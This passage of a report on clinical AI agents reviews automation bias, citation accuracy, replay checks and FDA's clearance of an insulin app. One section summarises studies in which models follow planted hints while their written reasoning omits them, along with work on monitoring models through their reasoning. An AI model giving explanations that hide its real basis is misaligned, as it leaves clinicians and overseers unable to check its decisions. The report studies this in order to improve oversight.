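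The physicians made larger corrections to the worse outline in 119 of the 169 pairs, so they were not simply approving what they saw. But they stopped correcting too early. Combining all 13 physicians' corrections into a consensus outline hardly helped and still left about 62 per cent of the error.

Some of these errors affected the dose. With a 3 mm safety margin, 38 per cent of the areas that the worse algorithm had left out received too little radiation. After the physicians' corrections, 23 per cent of the areas still outside the consensus outline received too little, and a 7 mm margin reduced that to 8 per cent. The researchers had selected places where algorithms disagreed, so the results do not describe a typical outline. A bladder cancer target also does not always follow a visible edge, so the missing piece of parotid in the worked case might be easier to correct.

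Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, made the more direct comparison between editing outlines and drawing them from scratch. Two oncologists with over ten years' experience outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand, and two months later edited outlines from a commercial program. A panel of three specialists drew the reference outlines, and the table gives Dice scores against them.

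| Structure, 25 patients | Program alone | Program, then edited (each oncologist) | Drawn by hand (each oncologist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate target | 0.74 | 0.81 and 0.80 | 0.85 and 0.83 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.81 and 0.86 | 0.84 and 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.94 and 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.91 |

Editing improved the program's prostate outlines but left them less accurate than the oncologists' own drawings. For the bladder, which has a clearer edge, editing was at least as good as drawing by hand. The two oncologists agreed more on the prostate when they edited (0.89) than when they drew by hand (0.78), so a hospital that measured quality by how often its doctors agree would have wrongly concluded that the program made their prostate outlines more accurate.

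Arjmandi and colleagues suggest automation bias as one explanation, but they also offer a more charitable one, that the oncologists may have consciously decided an outline was good enough and further editing was not worth the time. The researchers made a new plan for each set of outlines and found few important dose differences. This is only partly reassuring, because they appear to have judged each plan against the same outlines used to make it. Judged that way, a parotid can appear to be within its dose limit when part of it is missing from the outline. The study included only two oncologists and one program, so it cannot separate bias from judgement.

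### Wrong advice from language models

In most trials outside radiotherapy, doctors diagnose a written case or read an image. Because these trials are randomised, they allow a cleaner estimate of the effect of wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, other resources, or neither. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

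The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. Three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups. If the errors did not affect those three cases, scores on the other three fell by about 28 points. The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, even for people with training, but it does not show that wrong advice is worse than no advice, because no group worked without AI.

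An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while viewing both the scan and a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

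Wrong machine advice has also affected patient care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of heart tracings that software misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in a tenth of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

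It is easy to overestimate how often doctors follow wrong advice, because a doctor might have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) handled this problem well in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. In about half the consultations, the doctor could not see the suggestions.

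When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 per cent of consultations, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who could not see it. So most of what looked like deference to the assistant was ordinary error on hard cases. The 17-point difference might reflect over-reliance or chance, since it was not statistically significant. The assistant helped overall, raising the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three diagnoses was correct from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. However, at least one author was affiliated with the assistant's maker, and the doctors without the assistant had no reference material, which makes it look more useful.

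Planted errors and overall benefit are compatible. Suppose that doctors are right 75 per cent of the time alone, 90 per cent with correct advice and 45 per cent with wrong advice. If the advice is correct in a fraction p of cases, they do better with it when

90p + 45(1 − p) > 75

which means that p must be above two-thirds. These numbers are invented, but a trial that plants errors in half its cases will look bad for a tool that would help on average in practice. The patients who get the wrong advice are still much worse off, and for them the average gain is no consolation.

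### Whether explanations protect the reader

FDA's advice on independent review relies heavily on explanation. Jabbour and colleagues tested explanation in a 2023 *JAMA* study, with discouraging results. They gave 457 US clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw an image highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two declines was small enough to be chance.

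A highlighted patch on an X-ray gives a radiologist little to dispute, but a language model can write out a chain of reasons. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help radiologists diagnose more accurately. The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The output contained GPT-4's own errors, with none added by the researchers.

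Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did 12.2 percentage points better than those without help and 7.2 points better than those who saw only a diagnosis. This is good evidence that explanations help, but GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80 per cent of cases against 75). When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from GPT-4 giving better advice rather than from radiologists checking it better.

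When the first diagnosis on GPT-4's list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for a wrong single answer and 30 per cent for wrong step-by-step reasoning. FDA long treated a list as a protection against uncritical acceptance, but this result suggests the opposite. However, GPT-4 made its errors on different cases in each format, so the list may have been wrong on harder cases, which radiologists would have misdiagnosed anyway. Spitzer and colleagues had no equivalent of the hidden suggestions in the Spanish trial.

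They also found that the correctness of the explanation had little effect on whether radiologists followed the diagnosis. If that holds more widely, clinicians mainly judge the conclusion and treat the explanation as background. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A treatment plan made of chained steps is harder to verify than a single diagnosis beside its image, which is about as easy to verify as medical advice gets.

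### When clinicians do worse than the model

Clinicians can also harm patients by relying too little on machine advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to a language model, in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, which summarises the trial, reports a median score of 76 per cent for the group with the model and 74 for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only their usual resources.

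The physicians gained almost nothing from the model, even though it diagnosed better than they did. They may have overridden correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions, but the scores alone don't show which. Specialists may also have less to gain from a model's advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

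This is awkward for Criterion 4 because a physician who rejects good advice after reviewing it has used the independent judgement that the law is meant to preserve. A reviewer is valuable only if she rejects wrong plans more readily than right ones. The three physicists who flagged most of the correct margins show how someone can catch every error and still fail to do this. Studies that report only the share of errors caught omit how often reviewers reject correct plans, which hospitals also need to know.

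### What makes reviewers catch more

Time and fatigue appear to matter a great deal. *Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review*, an editorial on the chart-rounds experiment by Chera, Potters and Marks (2020), notes that the doctors spent an average of 75 seconds on each case. They detected 75 per cent of the flawed plans during the first half hour and 25 per cent during the last. Some people left before the end, which may explain part of the decline. The pace was fast but not extreme, since *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions* cites an average of about 2.7 minutes per plan for this kind of review, rising to seven if a case needs discussion.

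Expecting an error also helps reviewers find it. Word of the experiment spread among the senior doctors, and the detection rate rose from 33 per cent in the first five weeks to 73 per cent in the last four. Talcott and colleagues proposed shortening the meetings and routinely inserting flawed plans. A hospital using an agent could do this too, by occasionally sending its oncologists a plan with a known error and recording who approved it, provided the plan could never reach a patient. The hospital would then have its own figures on whether review was working, which neither the FDA nor the AI Act requires.

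Experience protects clinicians unevenly. It did not halve either the mammography effect or the contouring error. In the bladder study, physicians with more than two years of contouring experience left an estimated 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error than the least experienced did, or about 57 to 58 per cent if the least experienced left 70. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a much stronger protective effect of training level in breast imaging, but it used written cases and only 20 residents. Years of experience made no visible difference to whether the five physicists who reviewed the prostate plans noticed the wrong margins.

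How a screen presents information can matter more than who reads it. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, two of four trainee oncologists missed that a request for a head and neck patient named the wrong lymph node regions, which appeared in a dense list. After the designers rearranged the page, five new trainees caught every planted error. The groups were tiny, but a maker can test this sort of change in a week, and the missed error involved the same part of the body as the worked case.

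The same tests exposed two failures that no screen would have prevented. One radiation therapist described every planted error aloud and understood the danger, but approved the scans anyway because of distractions. The physicists who missed the gap in a target outline rated their confidence in the task at 4 out of 5. Reviewers' confidence is therefore poor evidence that they checked properly, and FDA would learn little from a usability test that relied on it.

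Asking clinicians for their own judgement before they see the advice is a popular proposal, but it has less evidence behind it than one might expect. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone and then again with a model's suggestions. Because everyone worked in that order, the study can measure what the suggestions added but not whether judging first made anyone more resistant to wrong ones. The contouring studies are more informative. In the prostate study, the two oncologists were more accurate when they drew the organ without seeing the program's outline, which is in effect judging first. Drawing by hand takes much longer, so a clinic might reserve it for the tumour or for one organ close to its dose limit.

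Moving the review earlier has more support from practice. Chera and colleagues want a group to approve the prescription and contours before planning starts, because people are reluctant to reopen finished work. At one of their institutions, 28 per cent of nearly 12,000 cases needed a change at that stage. About a third of the changes concerned the outlines of targets or organs, and another third a mismatch between the prescription and the contours. The changes included routine improvements as well as corrections of errors, and there was no comparison group, but an agent would settle the same things in steps 2 and 4 without showing anyone.

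In a survey reported in *Physician review of image registration and normal structure delineation*, only 19 per cent of respondents said their clinic had a formal process for physicians to review organ outlines. Of those respondents, 35 per cent reported that errors in the outlines were found before treatment began, compared with 16 per cent of the others. These figures are self-reported, and clinics with a formal process probably differ in other ways too.

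Software can do some of the checking. Gopan and colleagues estimated in 2016 that automatic plan checks could detect 29 per cent of the relevant errors in their own institution's records and 64 per cent of those in an international database. Given this difference, a checker that performs well on one hospital's errors may not perform well on another's.

### From one recommendation to a chain

In nearly all the trials with language models, the doctor sees a case and a single diagnosis, and can compare them directly. None of these trials tests whether a doctor would notice that the third of seven steps used a wrong result from the first.

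The Spanish assistant's design is the closest to that of a treatment-planning agent. One agent searched more than 1,000 clinical guidelines, another proposed diagnoses, and a separate component coordinated them. But the doctors saw only the resulting suggestions with brief reasons, and the results do not separate errors in the guideline search from errors in diagnosis.

The MD Anderson studies test multi-step plans, and their results for wrong margins are the closest available evidence on an early error that spreads through later steps. The studies differ from the worked case in several ways. The planning system follows a fixed sequence, and a person, not a language model, entered the wrong values. The margin study tested physicists but not the oncologists who would normally review the plan first. Court and colleagues also withheld the form showing the user's entries because they assumed,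 realistically, that reviewers often do not look at it. An agent's maker could object that people reviewing its agent's plans would have the full trace.

None of these experiments gave reviewers a trace, so whether one would help is an open question. A trace might have exposed the wrong margin at once, or reviewers might equally have missed it, as they missed the label in the target's name. A simple experiment could test this by giving some oncologists the finished plan, giving others the plan with its trace, and asking a third group to approve each stage separately, with the same errors hidden in all three. It would also need correct plans, to count false alarms, and at least one error in the cisplatin dose, since none of the radiotherapy studies included a drug.

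## Tests of whether an agent's record shows its real basis

A trace helps an oncologist review a plan only if it shows how the agent arrived at that plan. Criterion 4 assumes that the basis shown on the screen is the one the software used. For a rule-based alert, this is almost always true, because the clinician reads the same rule that the program ran. A language model generates its explanation the way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches what led to the recommendation.

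How much this matters depends on which part of the trace the oncologist reads. Ordinary software can record the tool calls with their inputs and outputs, and anyone can look up the cited sources. The written reasoning is the model's own account and is the hardest part to check.

### What a log of tool calls establishes

When the agent in the worked case calls the dose calculator, the program that runs the call can store the time, the height and weight the calculator received, and the number it returned. If that program writes the log, the model can't misreport the call there. An oncologist who finds "weight 70 kg" in the log can be confident that the calculator used 70 kg. She still doesn't know whether 70 kg was the right weight, whether the model interpreted the result correctly, or whether it should have called another tool as well.

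*MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 18 models choose tools. Its 107 clinical tasks involve scans, pathology slides and reports, and each takes two to four steps. Clinicians verified a correct sequence of tool calls for each task. GPT-5.4 scored highest overall, with 31.5 out of 100. Even when given the correct steps so far, it picked the right next tool only 23 per cent of the time, and no other model did better.

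Much of this failure came from using the tools rather than from medical errors. About 64 per cent of the runs had an interface or formatting error, and GPT-5.4 scored 60.7 when it answered without tools. When the researchers supplied the correct order of tools, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 31.3 to 66.4 points and GPT-5.4 to 49.5. This is a good reason to fix the order of the seven steps in advance instead of letting the model choose it. In 99 per cent of runs, the model also made fewer calls than the reference sequence. A maker could detect missing calls by comparing the log with a list of the calls the task requires.

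*DeepTumorVQA* (2026) tests agents on questions about tumours in CT scans. In one version, the tools returned correct measurements, but the agents rarely used the tool for looking up medical knowledge. It accounted for 1.3 per cent of calls, although 19 per cent of the questions needed it. On 17 to 18 per cent of questions, the agents repeated actions until they reached the step limit. Further training nearly eliminated these loops and raised accuracy from 46 to 64 per cent. The remaining errors were wrong conclusions from correct tool results. A clinician can catch such errors by reading the results and drawing her own conclusion.

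She has less chance when the tool result itself is wrong. In *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, 400 photographs of the back of the eye and asked it to detect glaucoma. The disease enlarges the cup, a hollow in the optic disc. Three segmentation programs each outlined the cup and disc and reported the ratio of their heights. When all three ratios were close to the truth, the model classified 83 per cent of the images correctly. Accuracy fell to 61 per cent when one ratio was wrong, and below 50 per cent when more than one was.

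In 178 of the 400 cases, the model was right from the photograph alone and wrong once it saw the tool results. Because other cases improved, average accuracy across patients with and without glaucoma fell only from 63.6 per cent without tools to 62.7 per cent with them. Wrong ratios looked the same as right ones, with the same format and number of decimal places. Similarly, a log would accurately record the parotid outline with a missing piece, but the outline would still be wrong.

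### Whether a second run would give the same plan

A trace records one run, and the same agent might treat the same patient differently on the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of a set of research and customer-service tasks. Where the model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its output. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, their consistency score for that task is

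consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A single failure in five runs lowers the score from 1 to (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. In a chained plan, order can change the result, for example if the agent sets the organ limits before retrieving the guideline.

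The agents coped well when the researchers made tools time out or return error messages, but some did worse when they reworded the instructions. Agents may therefore handle a tool that visibly fails much better than one that returns a wrong number without warning, although the evidence on these two kinds of failure comes from different models and tasks. None of the repeated tasks was medical, so the size of the problem in treatment planning is unknown.

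### Whether the cited sources support the claims

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Models used to fail on the first question. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* that earlier models often invented or misattributed references when researchers asked about orthopaedic guidelines.

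Invented references are now less of a problem than real ones that don't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on unsolved biomedical questions, found that almost every citation led to a real record, but 15.9 per cent of the real ones did not support their claims. The model that judged the citations read only titles and abstracts, so the full papers may have supported some of these claims. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it shows the public above its search results, did worse. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined them on medical questions and found that the cited text supported only 47.1 per cent of the 12,175 cited statements that could be checked.

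In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the test most similar to the guideline search in the worked case. They asked 14 models 222 questions about four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told the models to attach an exact quotation to every claim. The quotations let a clinician check an answer without opening another document. The table gives results for five of the models.

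| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that the quotations fully support | Claims with full support after a search for missing passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In most of the failures, the claim added a detail that its quotation did not support. Quotations very rarely contradicted the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin for a pregnant woman from 12 weeks' gestation. Its quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. Such gaps matter because clinicians act on dates and thresholds. Similarly, a guideline quotation that recommends cisplatin for this cancer would not support a plan's claim that the full dose is safe down to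 a clearance of 50.

The last column shows that the models had usually read the missing evidence but had not quoted enough of it. Makers can partly correct this, since most of the models improved when told to support every point in a sentence. They could also split an answer into single facts and check each against its source, the method that *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* tests.

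The test conditions were favourable, since the guidelines contained the answers and all the models received the same retrieved sections. A language model judged whether claims were supported, but its judgments closely matched those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims. The researchers warn that a fully supported claim can still be wrong, for instance because the guideline is out of date.

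An agent's citations of the patient's own record need a different check, because the agent may not have cited the most important document. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), reviewers saw the cited documents with the relevant passages highlighted, and a separate list of documents that the agent had retrieved but not cited. This let them tell whether the agent had never found a document or had found it and ignored or misread it. In the worked case, such a list would show the oncologist whether the agent's search had returned Tuesday's creatinine result.

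### How researchers test written reasoning

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the explanation is correct. Researchers cannot directly observe the process inside a large model, so most change the input and see what happens to the answer and the explanation.

One method is to remove information that should affect the choice. If a model's explanation for choosing a drug is the patient's kidney function, the researcher deletes the kidney result and checks whether the choice changes. Another method is to add a hint that should not affect the choice, then count how often the explanation mentions the hint in cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. For example, a researcher could add a line to this patient's notes saying that a previous doctor liked the weekly cisplatin regimen. If the agent then switches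 to that regimen but explains the choice only by the patient's hearing, the explanation omits a cause of the switch.

This research began with general questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed that biased prompts swayed models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. Lanham and colleagues shortened or corrupted the written reasoning and found that its influence on the answer varied greatly between tasks. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. For example, some models argued for the same answer to two questions that logically required opposite answers.

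Young extended the hint test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The share of explanations that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. A simple keyword search found mentions in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working text but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A clinician who reads only the final explanation may miss an influence that appears only in the working text. These percentages are approximate, because automatic scoring methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart on the same cases.

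### Results on medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They first asked each model to quote the part of the question behind each step of its reasoning, then blanked out those parts one at a time. Only about 10 per cent of the removals changed the answer.

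This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it may seem, because exam cases often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. If poor kidney function and poor hearing each rule out cisplatin, deleting either one doesn't change the answer, even though both are real reasons. The researchers describe their result as a lower limit on the influence of the stated steps, since they never removed two at once.

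The hints gave clearer results. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as correct, GPT-5 chose that option 74 per cent of the time, Claude 80 per cent and Gemini 85 per cent. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's responses mentioned the hint in 51 per cent of these cases, and the other two models' responses almost never did. Mentioning the hint did not make Claude more resistant to it, but it would have given a reader a reason to recheck the answer.

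Telling a model the correct answer outright is an artificial test, and the model might reasonably treat that answer as reliable information from the user. But medical records contain other people's conclusions, and clinicians sometimes copy these from note to note after they have stopped being true. An agent could adopt one of these conclusions and then justify it from the patient's test results. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

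*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the method, arguing from tests on small models that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A hint might lead a model to look for an argument that then does decide the answer, and counting mentions would classify that explanation as unfaithful. The objection is fair, so the hint tests probably exaggerate how often the stated reasons are irrelevant. They still show that the explanations omit influences a reviewer would want to know about.

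Written reasoning is still worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to models' reasoning did better than those that saw only their actions, and that leading models could generally, though not perfectly, be monitored this way. An oncologist learns something useful from reading "I could not find a recent creatinine," but much less from the absence of such a sentence. Correct answers can also follow invalid reasoning, as they often did, especially on harder problems, in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of school mathematics.

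The maker may not have the full reasoning to store. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed vendors' documentation in May and found that OpenAI returned summaries of its models' reasoning and that several Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. Frontier models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

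### When the stated grounds are enough

A maker could reply that the agent's real reasoning doesn't matter to the clinician if the grounds it states are enough by themselves to justify the recommendation. Experienced doctors often decide by instinct and find the guideline afterwards. A colleague who checks their advice compares the guideline with the patient and does not need to know how they decided.

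The reply fits one reading of Criterion 4, in which "basis" means the grounds that support a recommendation, not the process that produced it. FDA's advice on matching facts in the record to a guideline is closer to that reading. The grounds are enough only if they are true, leave out nothing that would change the decision, and support this recommendation over the alternatives. Some parts of the worked case meet these conditions better than others.

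| Recommendation | Grounds the agent might state | Are they enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not give cisplatin | Creatinine 1.6 on Tuesday, clearance 46, guideline minimum 50 | Yes, if the hospital has settled the formula and guideline |
| Three-week cisplatin instead of weekly | Good kidney function and hearing | No, if both regimens suit such a patient |
| This outline of the parotid | It follows the visible edge of the gland | No, she has to look at the scan |
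| This dose distribution | It meets every limit, and sparing the parotid more would harm tumour coverage | She can check the limits, but not the trade-off |

The argument works for the guideline match in the first row. The oncologist can confirm the test date, redo the calculation and read the passage, and the conclusion is just as sound even if the agent actually reached it by imitating similar cases. If the agent used the old creatinine, the grounds would look just as good but would leave out the newer result, and a more faithful account of the model's reasoning would not supply it.

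A written explanation is too imprecise to show whether a contour is correct. The agent could give the same explanation for the correct contour of 30 cubic centimetres and the faulty one of 24. The explanation therefore doesn't help the oncologist, who has to compare the contour with the scan.

The optimiser's trade-off is the hardest case because the evidence is in plans that the oncologist never sees. Suppose the limits for mean dose are 26 Gy to the parotid and 50 Gy to the pharynx. One plan gives them 24 and 45 Gy, and another gives 20 and 49 Gy. Both plans meet every limit, so meeting the limits cannot explain why the agent chose the first. The choice favours swallowing over saliva, and the agent made it when it set the optimiser's weights. The statement that further sparing would harm the tumour dose also depends on other plans. A maker could support it by showing two or three of those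 plans beside the chosen one, and the patient's preference might then decide between them.

Reasons that are enough to justify each patient's plan can also hide a bad pattern across many patients. Suppose 200 patients could each receive either cisplatin regimen, and the agent chooses between them based on the wording of the referral letter. Every explanation could cite true facts and a relevant guideline, and no oncologist would find anything wrong with her own patient's plan. A hospital could discover the pattern only by comparing many records, and for that purpose the agent's real basis for choosing matters a great deal.

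### Versions, replay and recomputation

To investigate a plan later, a hospital needs to know which software produced it, so the log should identify the versions of the language model, the instructions, each tool and the guideline. It should also contain everything the surrounding software gave the model, since the radiosurgery agent SAGE missed a required warning partly because its software had hidden earlier attempts from the model. The AI Act's logging duty would not clearly require this much detail.

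With such a log, the hospital can replay the run. An ordinary dose calculator should return the same number for the same inputs, so a difference means that the log or a version is wrong. The language model is less predictable, as the repeated runs by Rabanser and colleagues showed, so one different result proves little. The hospital would learn more from ten replays. If the model recommends the three-week regimen in seven of them and the weekly one in three, the oncologist learns that the choice was close, even if the original explanation sounded certain.

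Replay can also test an agent's explanation for a single patient. The hospital could change the creatinine from 1.0 to 1.6, leave everything else unchanged and run the agent several times. If it still recommends 182 mg of cisplatin while citing adequate kidney function, the stated reason does not determine the dose. Removing a copied note from the record would test whether the note influenced the recommendation without appearing in the explanation. There seems to be no published trial of replay on a treatment-planning agent, so its cost and usefulness in a clinic are uncertain.

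Independent recomputation has the advantage of not relying on the agent's account. In their glaucoma study, Zhang, Catalano and colleagues added a checker that saw the photograph and the tool results but not the main model's answer, and decided which results the main model could use. Average accuracy across patients with and without the disease rose from 62.7 to 73.0 per cent. The checker was a second copy of the same model, so the gain came from separating the task of judging the tool results from the task of working out an answer, rather than from a better model. An agent that did both at once scored only 54.4 per cent. The checker helped much less on chest X-rays, where most tool results were already useful.

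The checker accepted about one in five wrong outlines. Without the photograph it accepted 27 to 31 per cent of them, which supports checking against the original data. It also rejected 13 per cent of the correct outlines in patients with glaucoma and 24 per cent in patients without it. If 5 of every 100 parotid outlines were wrong and a checker performed equally well on CT scans, it would catch four of them, miss one, and reject 12 to 23 correct ones. The oncologist would have to look at all the rejected outlines to find the four wrong ones.

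## What products on the market and FDA's decisions show

UpDoc, an insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is the closest thing to a treatment agent that FDA has cleared. Patients can speak or type to it, and it tells them how much insulin to take, but it calculates each dose from rules set by the patient's clinician. FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025. Its maker, UpDoc (2026), announced the clearance on 25 June and called the app the first medical device software to use "patient-facing large language models".

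### How UpDoc works

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients, and a cloud application that contains a conversation service called the UpDoc Agent and a separate clinical service. In the portal, the clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the method for adjusting the dose, and instructions for high or low blood sugar. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and the software applies the clinician's rules to work out the next dose.

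The summary that FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter gives the limits. By default, the software can change a dose by at most 20 per cent at a time, though the clinician can set a different limit. It can increase the dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and decrease it daily. Repeated decreases alert the clinician. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan covers, the software may change the dose or lock itself. If the plan does not cover the symptom, the software always locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

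That last rule is the main reason to call the design bounded. UpDoc stops when it meets something unexpected, whereas the radiotherapy agent in the worked case uses its language model to decide what to do.

The clinician also reviews at a different point. Before the first dose, she approves a rule that will govern every dose. She can work out by hand what the rule will do with a reading of 180, which no oncologist can do with a plan optimiser. Approving a rule in advance suits a treatment that repeats the same small decision for months. A radiation plan is new for each patient, so there is much less to approve beforehand.

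Criterion 4 did not affect the clearance, because UpDoc gives its instructions to patients and the exemption covers only recommendations to health care professionals. The app would be a device no matter how well it explained its doses.

### A misheard number

Fixed dosing rules do not protect a patient from a wrong input. Suppose UpDoc averages three morning readings and the target range is 80 to 130 mg/dL. The patient's readings are 118, 120 and 122, which average 120, so the dose should stay the same. But the patient says "one-eighteen" and the app records 180. The average becomes about 141, so the rule raises the dose. The calculation is correct but uses a wrong input, as it did for the parotid gland with a piece missing.

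The limits reduce the harm from one such mistake, since a patient on 20 units would go to 24 at most. If the error recurred, the next two increases would take the dose to 28.8 and then 34.6 units, unless it reached the clinician's maximum first. The patient might notice the wrong figure in the app's log. A glucose meter that sends its readings directly would avoid the problem.

Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies the same weak point. It argues that the main risk in this design is a language model extracting the wrong facts or sending them to the wrong place, rather than inventing an insulin dose. Innolitics infers part of the design from the company's patents, which may not match the cleared product. FDA's two documents give no figure for how often the voice or chat interface records a wrong value.

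### The device type and the evidence

FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), the database entry for clearance K253281, lists UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. FDA regulates that device type under 21 CFR 868.1890, "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which it evidently wrote with lung tests in mind. According to Innolitics, the regulation covers devices that calculate values from empirical equations, puts them in class II, and lacks the detailed special controls common in newer regulations.

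UpDoc showed that it was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older system that also calculates the next insulin dose under a clinician's instructions. Patients type their readings into d-Nav. UpDoc adds voice and chat, accounts for symptoms, and can raise the dose more often than d-Nav's limit of once a week. FDA accepted that the two have the same intended use. According to the company's summary, d-Nav had never had a design-related recall.

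The company submitted software and cybersecurity testing, along with usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks, but it did no clinical testing for the submission. Its press release mentions a clinical trial that its founders ran at Stanford. Innolitics identifies this as a trial of voice-based insulin management that finished in December 2022. The trial cannot have tested the app with GPT-4, one of the models the company was reportedly using by January 2024, because GPT-4 was not released until March 2023.

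FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan for the app. Under the plan, updated software must pass every automated test and keep its "deterministic insulin dosing logic", and values imported from other sources must match manually entered ones exactly. A company can meet such requirements when its software always gives the same dose for the same inputs. To meet them with a radiotherapy agent whose plans vary between runs, the maker would first have to define how much variation was acceptable.

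The listed changes include voice commands and new languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, but not a change of language model. Adding a language to an ordinary app means translating its menus, but for a model that processes patients' speech, it also creates a new source of misheard numbers and symptoms, which the testing would have to cover.

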